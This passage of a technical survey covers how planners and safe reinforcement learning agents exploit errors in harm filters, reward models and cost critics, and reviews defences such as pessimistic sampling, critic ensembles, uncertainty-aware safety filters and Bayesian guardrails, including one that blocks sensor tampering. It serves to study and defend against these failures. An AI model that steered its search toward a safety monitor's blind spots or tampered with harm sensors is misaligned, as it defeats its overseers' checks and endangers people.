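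N* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

Suppose the correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. N* is about 7 if the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, but about 3,000 if theirs is 1.25. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether a test with 256 answers shows the decline. The formula leaves out how common each group is, which matters when one is rare.

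Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had higher average rewards across their settings, but the rewards of incorrect answers often varied more. Their reward models included the Skywork model from the safety experiment, although they didn't test it on harm. They also proposed a rule that estimates N* from the unlabelled rewards and stops the search there. The rule assumes that wrong answers are the lower-scoring group, but false acceptances may not score lower, because a harmful answer can be very helpful.

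### Limiting the search leaves the filter's errors in place

Wachi and colleagues also show how to cap the amplification. Let κ be the share of false acceptances among the proposals that pass the filter. Let q_pass be the distribution of those proposals and p the distribution of the returned plan. Then

|P(returned plan is harmful) − κ| ≤ √[ χ²(p‖q_pass) κ(1 − κ) ]

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the same way as the proof of the bound on a planner's misplaced gains, except that a plan's error is 1 if it is a false acceptance and 0 otherwise. If the planner keeps the χ² divergence below a fixed value, the limit stays the same however many plans it draws.

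The limit can be loose. With a contamination κ of 9.1% and a χ² divergence of 1, it allows a harmful answer up to 38% of the time. If the divergence is zero, the planner picks at random from the accepted answers and still returns a harmful one 9.1% of the time. Restraining the search therefore limits amplification but doesn't lower κ. That requires a better filter, such as one trained on adversarial examples.

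To apply the limit, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which caps the learned rewards and then picks an accepted plan at random. The weights rise linearly above a cutoff, much like those of Bakshi and Bose. A parameter β sets how cautious the method is. In the simulation, β = 1 kept the rate of harmful plans between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With 8,192 proposals, the rate was 4.2% at β = 0.1 and 15.2% at β = 0.02.

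In the language-model experiment, the cautious method kept the rate of harmful answers closer to the original contamination when Beaver ranked the answers. With Skywork, it did worse than an unrestrained search, returning harmful answers 8.7% of the time instead of 6.8%, because Skywork's ranking helped screen out harmful answers and the method used that ranking less.

Engineers therefore need to know which situation they are in before they restrain a search. They could label a sample of accepted, high-reward plans as safe or harmful and see which kind becomes scarce first as the reward rises. This takes many labels if false acceptances are rare.

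The theory covers only plans that the planner draws independently from a fixed distribution and filters once. A plan can be a whole sequence of actions, but the planner can't use earlier scores to decide what to propose next. This excludes CEM, systems that revise their own answers, agents that plan as they go, and tree search, which extends the most promising partial plans. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods could amplify a filter's errors more, because they repeatedly steer new proposals towards high scores, but they leave open whether this happens and how large the effect would be.

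### Subtracting predicted harm from the reward

Other methods use a learned cost to adjust the ranking instead of discarding plans. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank a chatbot's answers by r − λĉ. They choose λ, the Lagrange multiplier, on a small set of prompts so that the average predicted cost meets a budget. Average predicted cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds λ.

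Unlike a hard filter, the weighted sum counts small differences in predicted harm, but a large enough reward can outweigh a harm that the cost model predicted correctly. The budget limits only the average predicted cost.

Chittepu and colleagues evaluated their method with separate learned reward and cost models. By those models' scores, the calibrated λ balanced helpfulness and harm better than λ = 0. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, best-of-N scored about the same for every λ. They attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. Alternatively, the search may have improved the learned cost more than it reduced actual harm. Human ratings could help distinguish the two explanations.

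In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) keep a running safety budget while the chatbot writes and heavily penalize answers that use it up. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. In their tests, the method had safety rates of 91% and 100% on two chatbots, while weighted-sum versions of other methods failed to meet the constraint. However, the same learned cost model defined the budget and determined the safety rates, so a harmful answer that it wrongly accepted would count as safe, even in the 100% result.

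## Cost critics in safe reinforcement learning

The filters and cost models in the previous section stayed fixed while the planner searched. In safe reinforcement learning, the policy and the estimate of its future cost train together, so an error in one can cause errors in the other. An estimate that is too low for one action can lower the estimates for other actions and weaken the penalty that restrains the policy.

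### Training a policy under a cost limit

Researchers usually describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In each state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r and a cost c, and moves to a new state whose probability depends only on s and a. The agent needs a policy π that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the average total cost within a limit d. For example, the delivery robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of a pedestrian, and its operators might allow an average total of 10 per 400-step trip.

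The harm predictor is a cost critic, a network that estimates the future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy:

Q_c(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count for less. A reward critic Q_r does the same for rewards. Discounting makes the critic's values much smaller than the total for a trip, so the limit has to shrink too. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, multiply the limit for an episode of T steps by

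(1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.975, the robot's limit of 10 per trip becomes d = 1.0.

After each step, training moves the estimate Q̂_c(s, a) towards a target:

c + γ Q̂_c(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. The critic therefore learns partly from its own estimates.

To enforce the limit, primal-dual methods put a price λ on cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, and solve

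min_{λ≥0} max_π E[Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d)]

Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise Q̂_r − λQ̂_c and adjusting the price with a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Q̂_c − d))

The Lagrange multiplier on the cost rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as often the most practical way to train constrained policies.

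### How an underestimate spreads

When λ is positive, policy updates favour actions with low estimated cost. Some of these estimates are low partly because of error, so the chosen actions tend to cost more than predicted. This can happen even if the policy doesn't compare every action. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) shows that gradual policy updates against a reward critic lead to overestimated rewards, and it measures such overestimates on simulated robots. With a cost critic, the estimates are too low instead, because the updates favour low estimates rather than high ones.

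The low estimates then enter the critic's targets. Suppose the estimates are too low by B on average, and too low by a further δ for the actions that the policy prefers. The recorded cost c is correct, so the target's error comes only from the estimate for the next step, and training settles where

B = γ(B + δ), which gives B = γδ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.975, B is 39 times δ. If the policy favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and this lowers the critic's estimate by 0.01 at each step, the final estimate is about 0.4 too low, against a limit of 1.0.

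The update to the multiplier λ uses the same estimate. Suppose the robot's policy has a true cost of 1.3, or 13 per trip, so λ should rise by 0.3η. If the critic estimates the cost at 0.9, λ falls by 0.1η instead. The next policy update then penalizes cost less, and the robot drives closer to pedestrians.

A planner with a fixed predictor could repeat the same mistake forever, but an agent in training observes the results of its actions. When it takes an action whose cost the critic underestimates, the new data raise the estimate. This correction is slower in off-policy methods, which reuse data recorded under older policies, than in on-policy methods, which learn only from the latest policy's data. In either case, the robot has to come too close to people before the critic can correct its estimate.

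### Why a constant error can break a limit

Suppose the robot can follow a careful policy with a true cost of 0.9 or a faster one with a true cost of 1.3. If the reward critic overestimates the reward of both by the same amount, the faster policy still has the higher estimated reward, by the same margin. If the cost critic underestimates both costs by 0.4, it still ranks the policies correctly by cost. But its estimates are 0.5 and 0.9, so the faster policy appears to meet the limit of 1.0, as it would if the limit were 1.4 and the estimates were accurate.

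If a cost critic underestimates every policy's cost by the same amount, a search can't favor policies with larger errors, as in the earlier example of fog that lowered every collision prediction equally. A policy can therefore exceed its cost limit because of an underestimate, even without any implicit adversarial search.

### Estimates checked against test episodes

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the critic underestimates cost in SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a popular off-policy method. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within the cost limit.

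They replaced the single critic with several, and used an upper confidence bound (UCB) on the cost:

Q̂_UCB(s, a) = mean of Q̂_i(s, a) + k × standard deviation of Q̂_i(s, a)

The method takes the mean and standard deviation over four or six critics, depending on the task, and uses k = 0.5 on all but one. With k = 0, it broke the limit much more often, and on two navigation tasks it never settled on a policy that met the limit. The critics learn from the same data and differ only in their initial weights, so their disagreement may understate their error, as it did with Bakshi and Bose's reward models.

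The safety margin costs reward, because it also rules out some policies that are actually within the limit. To recover some of that reward, Wu and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts a further penalty of (ρ/2)(Q̂_UCB − d)². In the policy update, this has the effect of replacing λ with

λ̃ = max(0, λ + ρ(Q̂_UCB − d))

With λ = 2 and ρ = 10, a cost estimate 0.1 above the limit immediately raises the effective weight on cost to 3, and an estimate 0.1 below lowers it to 1. The policy oscillates less, so it collects more data near the limit. As the critics' estimates there become more similar, the margin shrinks and the policy can operate closer to the limit. In experiments, removing the penalty caused severe oscillations that hurt both reward and safety, while a very large ρ slowed the improvement in reward.

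Wu and colleagues also tested the combined method, which they call CAL, on an advertising platform, where it bid for advertisers who had each set a target return on investment. In the fourth week, the violation rate was 17.3% with CAL and 19.5 to 23.1% with four other methods. CAL brought in more than twice the payments of any of them. The comparison did not include the critics' errors.

### Underestimation without old data

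Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that critics also underestimate cost in on-policy methods. They tested constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian. CPO enforces the limit at each update and keeps the new policy close to the old one. PID Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier according to the current violation, the accumulated violation and the rate of change. In both methods, the critic's estimates were consistently below the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Since both are on-policy, reusing old data can't be the only cause of the underestimation.

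*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) also guards against a constant error in the critic, because it sets the Lagrange multiplier from sampled costs instead of the critic's estimates. A critic that underestimated cost by the same amount everywhere would not loosen the cost limit. The critic's errors can therefore mislead the policy only if they are larger for some actions than for others.

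Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states from the previous round of training and adds a cost for visiting similar ones:

c_I = √( Σ_i ξ / (distance(s, s_i)² + ξ) )

The sum runs over the ten nearest stored states, and ξ is 0.001. A stored state identical to the current one contributes 1 to the sum, and one at a squared distance of 0.001 contributes ½. The critic then learns from c + βc_I instead of c. The weight β rises when the critic underestimates the cost of recent episodes and falls when the critic overestimates that cost. β also shrinks to zero over time, so that the extra cost doesn't distort the final estimates.

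The experimenters trained MICE on four navigation tasks and on four tasks in which robots had to run without breaking a speed limit. MICE violated the constraints much less than the competing methods, with similar or better reward, and on the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its critic's error approached zero. Learning two cost critics and using the higher estimate reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it. That approach borrows an idea from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*.

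When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with the same constant in every state, the policies performed worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This makes sense if the critic's errors are uneven, since a constant doesn't steer the policy away from any particular state. However, the memory could also help by preserving information about rare dangers that the critic would otherwise lose, so its success doesn't show that the policy was selecting for errors.

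### Setting the price from measured cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated robots to navigate from camera images. When the critic's estimates set the multiplier, their bias kept the robots from learning safe policies, and the techniques from the 2018 work on reward critics didn't help. When the experimenters instead set the multiplier from the actual cost of each training episode, the robots learned policies that met the limit on nearly all six tasks.

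A short calculation shows why measured costs help. If C_k is the cost of episode k, each update changes λ by at least η(C_k − d). Adding up K updates gives

average cost − d ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove for teams of agents that if the penalty weight on cost stops growing, the long-run average cost meets the limit, however wrong the critic is. But the weight may never stop growing. In an example they construct, the cost predictor misses the cost of an unsafe action. The weight rises without limit and the policy stays unsafe, because the predictor gives it no direction in which to reduce the cost. Measured costs can therefore correct an error that all actions share, but not a predictor's failure to detect the cost of a particular action.

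Shmueli and Shperberg also trained policies inside a world model, using its predicted costs. In 17 of 18 runs, the model predicted less cost than the policy incurred, and in the two cases they quote, the prediction was about a third too low. One of these cases was a battle in the video game StarCraft between two teams of eight soldiers. The cost was the number of soldiers lost, plus the number of survivors if the team failed to defeat the enemy, and the limit was zero. The table compares ways to set the penalty on cost, with results averaged over three training runs.

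| How the price was set | Price at the end | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| From predicted cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| From measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

The learned penalty weight was less than half as high with predicted costs as with measured costs, as one would expect if underestimates weaken the penalty. But the two conditions differed in cost by about one standard deviation between runs, so with three runs each, that difference could be due to chance. A fixed weight of 1 did best, while at a weight of 5 the soldiers avoided combat and lost every battle. The predictions were good enough to steer the policy towards lower cost, and the main problem seems to have been that the learned weight rose too slowly.

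### Exploration within a cost limit

Off-policy agents can also collect data with a policy that explores more than the one they are training. This finds better actions sooner but can lead the agent into danger. COX-Q, by Li and colleagues, restricts such exploration. If the estimated cost is above the limit, it removes the part of a proposed change that would raise the estimated cost or lower the estimated reward. If the estimate is below the limit, it keeps the change small enough that the estimate stays below the limit. Five critics predict the whole distribution of future cost instead of only its average.

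Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on five navigation tasks, with ten training runs each, and compared the critic's estimates with recorded costs. Early in training, the critic underestimated costs and the policy exceeded the cost limit. The bias then approached zero. The other off-policy methods were too cautious or unstable. Versions of COX-Q without the restricted exploration did about as well on these tasks, where reward and cost rarely pushed exploration in conflicting directions. They conclude that the main obstacle is underestimating rare costs, not exploration.

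They also trained a simulated car in three traffic situations. The table shows collisions in 2,000 test trips for each situation. The last column shows the total number of collisions and departures from the road while the methods were collecting training data. The ORAC method explores optimistically without enforcing a cost limit.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Unsafe events in training |
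|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | 331 | 183 | 195 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 33 | 55 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many collisions as SAC-Lag in each situation. ORAC came close to COX-Q in the tests but had more than twice as many unsafe events in training, and it ran out of time on 887 of the 2,000 overtaking trips. In this experiment ORAC used the same type of critic as COX-Q, so much of the improvement over SAC-Lag may come from the critics. The experimenters trained each method only once, so small differences could be due to chance. In the overtaking scenario, other cars changed lanes instantly and without signalling, so even an accurate critic might not have prevented every crash.

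The designers' choice of costs mattered too. In earlier trials, Li and colleagues had assigned a lower cost to leaving the road than to a collision, and the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding collisions. The policy was exploiting those costs, so the critic need not have made any mistake.

### Separating selection from other causes

If training acts as an implicit adversarial search, we would expect the critic to underestimate costs, but underestimation can have other causes. A new critic's estimates typically start near zero, and costs in these tasks are never negative, so it underestimates the cost of costly actions before any selection occurs. If each update closes a fraction α of the gap to a fixed target, a fraction (1 − α)^m remains after m updates. With α = 0.01, 37% of the gap remains after 100 updates. If the policy becomes riskier in the meantime, the estimates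 fall further behind the true costs.

Rare costs can add to the problem by creating more errors for the policy to select. Suppose a crossing causes an incident on 1 visit in 100, and the critic has data from 50 visits. There is a 61% chance that the data contain no incident, so the critic would estimate zero risk. Otherwise, the observed rate is at least twice the true one. The estimates are right on average over many such crossings, but the critic would estimate zero risk for most of them, and a policy that seeks low cost will prefer those.

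Distribution shift is another possible cause. A new policy may visit states that are scarce in the data, where the critic is less accurate. Such errors can go in either direction, so shift alone doesn't explain why the estimates are usually too low.

Wu, Gao and their colleagues tested the critic only on the current policy, so the gaps they found could combine all of these causes. Comparing different actions in the same state would reveal more. Experimenters could return a simulator to a recorded state and try the policy's preferred action in some runs and an equally familiar alternative in others, following the same policy afterwards. Slow learning and rare costs should affect both actions about equally. If the critic underestimates the preferred action's cost by more, the policy is probably selecting for errors. Thind and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared optimized and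 random industrial designs at the same distance from the limit.

Experimenters could also fix λ at zero, so that the policy ignores the cost estimates. If the critic still underestimated the cost by as much, selection for low estimates couldn't be the reason. But the policy would also become riskier, and the estimates of a slow critic might then lag further behind the true cost.

Another approach is to add errors of a known size. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added zero-mean noise to the value estimates in a reward critic's targets. The noise biased targets that used the highest-valued action, but hardly affected those that averaged over the policy's own actions. SAC-Lag's cost critic also averages over the policy's actions, so selection has to enter through policy training. To test for this, experimenters could add a fixed pattern of errors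 to the cost estimates that the policy trains on, then check whether the policy moves towards actions whose estimated costs the errors lower.

Researchers could isolate the effect of rare costs by spreading the same costs over more steps. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) does this by dividing the cost of a failure among the steps that led to it. The total cost of each episode and the best policy stay the same, but the critic sees nonzero costs at many more steps. If the critic then underestimated costs by less, the rarity of costs would be at least partly responsible for the original underestimation.

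Rare costs don't explain every shortfall, because Shmueli and Shperberg found one of 35% on a running task where the robot incurs a cost at every step above the speed limit. In the StarCraft battle, their world model's per-step cost predictions were off by less than 1% on recorded data, so the error there probably came mostly from the predicted future states.

There is also some evidence against slow learning as the explanation. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues gave the competing methods up to 20 updates per step of experience, which improved their rewards but made them no better at meeting the cost limits. However, the extra updates trained the policy as well as the critic, so they could have strengthened the selection of the critic's errors while helping the critic catch up. Giving extra updates to the critic alone would separate the two effects.

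## Rejecting plans about which the predictor is unsure

A search can exploit the errors of a cost critic or any other harm predictor, but an agent that could tell where its predictor is unreliable could be more careful there. Pessimism does this by raising the harm estimate of each plan in proportion to the predictor's uncertainty about it:

ĉ(x) + k u(x)

Here u(x) is the uncertainty and k sets how cautious the agent is. Wu and colleagues used an upper confidence bound of this form for their cost critics. Designers can also veto any plan whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, even if its predicted harm is low.

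In the earlier building-site example, a robot that compared 10,000 routes chose a building site 96% of the time, because the predictor's errors varied four times as much there as on paved routes. If the robot knew the standard deviation of the errors on each kind of route and added k standard deviations to each prediction, it would choose a building site about 25% of the time with k = 1 and about 1% of the time with k = 2.

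### Estimating uncertainty with several predictors

Engineers often estimate the uncertainty by training an ensemble, a set of predictors that start from different random weights, and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose five predictors put the collision risk of a route at 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.02. The mean is 0.03, which is within a limit of 0.05. But the standard deviation is also 0.03, so the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.09, and the robot rejects the route.

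In the loading yard, however, all five predictors might give a risk of 0.01, because none of them learned from recordings of chains. The standard deviation is then zero and the yard passes. A larger k doesn't help, since it multiplies zero.

Adding predictors helps only against mistakes they don't share. Suppose a dangerous route passes only if all five predictors miss the danger, and each misses it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, 1 dangerous route in 100,000 passes, so a search over 500 dangerous routes has a 0.5% chance of finding one that passes. But if all five miss the hazard on 1 dangerous route in 100 because it is absent from their training data, the chance is over 99%. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and representations can make the parts of a system fail together, and the reward models that Bakshi and Bose tested understated their error on the planner's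 own proposals.

### Pessimism during training

In an early design, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, built pessimism into the critic itself. Their critic estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot's fall. Besides fitting the recorded outcomes, training minimizes

α [ average Q̂_c over recorded actions − average Q̂_c over the policy's actions ]

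This raises the estimates for actions that the current policy is likely to choose and lowers them for recorded actions. The two effects cancel where the policy's choices match the data, so the critic's estimates rise most for actions that the policy is likely to choose but that are rare in the data. Without this change, selection would make the estimates for those actions too low.

The overestimates also add up. If the critic overstates the extra risk of the policy's actions by Δ on average, the paper's upper bound on the failure probability falls by Δ/(1 − γ), which is 40Δ when γ = 0.975.

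When the robot acts, it draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimate from the critic. This favours any underestimates that remain in the critic. On five simulated tasks, including walking and pushing a block, the method cut the rate of failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. One of those earlier methods, which used an ensemble of critics, also came close to zero failures, but later in training.

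Quite a few failures remained even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the limit to zero, because a new critic is inaccurate until the robot has failed a few times. Failures dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes. Stricter limits made the robots slower to learn their tasks.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied pessimism to planning with a learned world model. Their method, CAP, adds a penalty to the predicted cost of every step, based on how wrong the model might be there. For problems with a finite number of states S and actions A, the penalty is proportional to

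u = √[ (S / 8n) ln(4SA / δ) ]

where n is the number of times the data contain that action in that state. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that meets the cost limit with the penalty also meets it in reality. The proof bounds the model's error for all states and actions at once, so a search can't get around the guarantee by finding an unlucky policy.

But the penalty is often too large to use. With 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 examples of every action in every state, u is 1.14. The method then multiplies u by γ and by an upper bound on total future cost. If each step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.975, the penalty is about 44 per step. Ma and colleagues point out that there may then be no policy that meets the limit.

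In practice they use a rougher measure of uncertainty, multiply it by a weight κ, and adjust κ after each episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + η(measured cost − limit))

This resembles setting the Lagrange multiplier from measured costs, but a higher κ discourages only uncertain actions rather than all costly ones. The measured cost comes from plans the planner selected, so κ responds to the errors that the search exploits. However, κ rises only after a plan has exceeded the limit. CAP had no violations while training in small grid worlds. On simulated robots, some of which used camera images, it needed less data and had fewer violations than earlier methods.

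### Treating unfamiliar outcomes as failures

A safety filter watches the actions of a separate task policy and overrides those that would lead to failure. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* counts an imagined future as a failure if it contains an accident or if the world model is too unsure about it. It computes a margin for each predicted state z:

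min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

ℓ(z) is negative if the state looks like an accident, and the second term is negative if the uncertainty u exceeds a threshold ε. The filter learns from imagined futures which situations can no longer avoid a negative margin. It can therefore step in before the robot reaches unfamiliar territory.

The uncertainty matters because a bad plan's predicted future may look fine. In one example, a world model with no data on a car entering a certain hazard predicted that the car would jump from the hazard to a safe place. In a test without any recorded failures, a filter that judged familiarity by the predicted state alone detected 56% of unsafe states. A filter that also considered the action detected 87%, and one that used disagreement within an ensemble detected 95%. These results fit the earlier finding that a bad plan's forecast doesn't show that the plan is bad.

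The experimenters set ε with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold with a known error rate. They measured the uncertainty on familiar trajectories and chose ε so that only a small share of those trajectories would trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter catches any particular share of unfamiliar dangers. Setting ε 0.3 too high reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognized from 95% to 43%.

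In a simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Conservative critic | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar outcomes | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
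| The same, but counting random noise as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The full filter halved the failures, but it overrode more than a third of the actions. The last row shows why the designers separated lack of knowledge from randomness. A familiar action can still have a variable outcome, and a filter that vetoes actions for either kind of uncertainty leaves many tasks unfinished. The conservative critic used the technique that Bharadhwaj and colleagues had adapted, and it did slightly worse than a filter for known failures. But it learned only from recorded data, while theirs kept collecting more.

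A filter can also fail in familiar surroundings if its critic was trained on the wrong actions. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, point out that such critics are usually trained on the actions of the fallback policy, which is meant only to maintain safety. When the filter is used, the critic has to evaluate the actions of the task policy, which rarely appeared in its training data. For example, if the task is to lift an open bag of sweets, the fallback policy may never grasp the bag.

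Their remedy is to train the critic on equal amounts of data from both policies. They tested this on a real robot arm, using a lifting motion that always spilled the sweets without the filter. When the critic was trained without task data, the filtered robot still spilled the sweets in 20% of trials and moved erratically. Training the critic on both kinds of data led to fewer safety violations.

Nakamura and colleagues also compared two ways of intervening, in 60 trials with a learned task policy. Without a filter, the robot spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A filter that switched to the fallback policy whenever it detected danger prevented every spill, but the robot then failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials, so it succeeded no more often. Their own filter samples many actions and, among those that the critic accepts, picks the one closest to the task policy's choice.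 It also prevented every spill, and the robot succeeded in 80% of trials. The higher success rate required a critic whose scores worsened gradually as danger approached. With a critic whose scores changed abruptly, success stayed at 38%.

### Penalizing unusual answers

Pessimism can also be applied to best-of-N sampling from a language model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network does this less accurately for unusual answers, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty. They subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward and returned the answer with the highest adjusted reward.

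They tested the method on correct answers to reasoning problems rather than on harm. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy when the planner chose from 512 answers:

| Problems | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
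| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward alone had peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers, so the penalty prevented most of the decline that came with more answers. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward worked best, because the reward model was so unreliable that using it at all lowered accuracy.

The penalty's success may be partly due to formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also didn't give its final number in the required format, which would make it unusual whether or not it was right. The penalty measures how familiar an answer is, and familiar answers aren't necessarily safe. If a chatbot often gives harmful answers to some type of request, those answers would be familiar. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over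 to safety tasks, but this would need testing.

What the small network learned to reproduce also mattered. When its target was a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%. A network that reproduced the reward model more accurately performed slightly worse, probably because it had also become accurate on unusual answers. Engineers therefore can't judge such a detector by how well it fits its training data.

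### The worst plausible theory

An ensemble contains only a few of the predictors that would fit the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes considering all plausible theories of the world and rejecting an action if any of them predicts too much harm. The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The majority could outvote that member, but the committee's highest harm estimate is always at least as high as that member's.

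Some theories are more plausible than others, so each has a posterior probability, which combines its prior probability with how well it predicted the data. Rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. For example, a delivery robot might have four theories about the loading yard:

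| Theory | Posterior | Predicted collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.038, so the yard would be allowed under a limit of 0.05. With α = 0.05, theories A, B and C are plausible, and C's prediction of 0.20 makes the robot refuse. With α = 0.1, only A and B are plausible. The worst prediction is then 0.02, which is lower than the average, so using the worst prediction is less cautious than averaging.

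The paper proves that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains among the plausible ones. In that case, the worst plausible prediction is never lower than the true probability of harm for any action at any time, so the bound holds however many plans the planner compares. An ensemble's mean plus two standard deviations has no such guarantee.

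If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent can eventually use a simpler rule, which selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have an equal or higher product only if it predicts at least as much harm.

Both results assume that the true theory is among those considered and that the agent can calculate the posteriors exactly. The required α can also be tiny. The paper's simulation has 1,024 possible settings with equal prior probability, so 90% confidence requires an α below about 0.0001. With an α that small, the agent has to take even very improbable theories into account.

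In the simulation, an agent chose among ten actions, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything. With a large α, the worst plausible prediction was still usually too high overall, but most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, it was usually too low. A limit on each action can also be too loose for a whole episode. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a limit of 10% per action, since 25 actions that each had a 10% chance of an explosion would cause one 93% of the time.

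Harm records can also be wrong. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when a sensor records it. The two make the same predictions while the sensor works, so the data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are likely to remain plausible. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering.

Later proposals extend the idea to guardrails for other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the probability of harm in a scenario is undefined if the predictor assigns the scenario zero probability. It suggests rejecting questions about very improbable scenarios, especially if they could involve harm, which would in effect reject unfamiliar plans.

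The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more compared with giving no answer. If the risk without an answer is 1% and the set amount is log 2, the guardrail blocks answers that would raise the risk to about 2% or higher. The proposal also limits the total increase over a sequence of answers, which addresses small risks that add up.

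### Lost reward and misjudged uncertainty

Pessimism can greatly reduce reward without ensuring safety. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, compared methods that learn only from recorded data, on four simulated tasks in which robots had to run within a speed limit. One method, CPQ, assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. It met the cost limit on three tasks, but on the Ant task it earned less reward than the worst recorded run, and on the Walker task it earned only slightly more. On the fourth task, its cost was almost 15 times the limit.

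Guo and colleagues' method met the limit on all four tasks and earned far more than CPQ on those two. It was also pessimistic, since it used an upper confidence bound on cost and kept the policy close to recorded behaviour. The loss of reward therefore depends on how designers apply pessimism as well as how much they use.

A pessimistic robot may also stay pessimistic longer than necessary. If it has few recordings of the car park, it will avoid the car park even though the route is safe, so it won't collect the recordings that would reduce its uncertainty. Engineers could break this cycle by driving the robot there under supervision.

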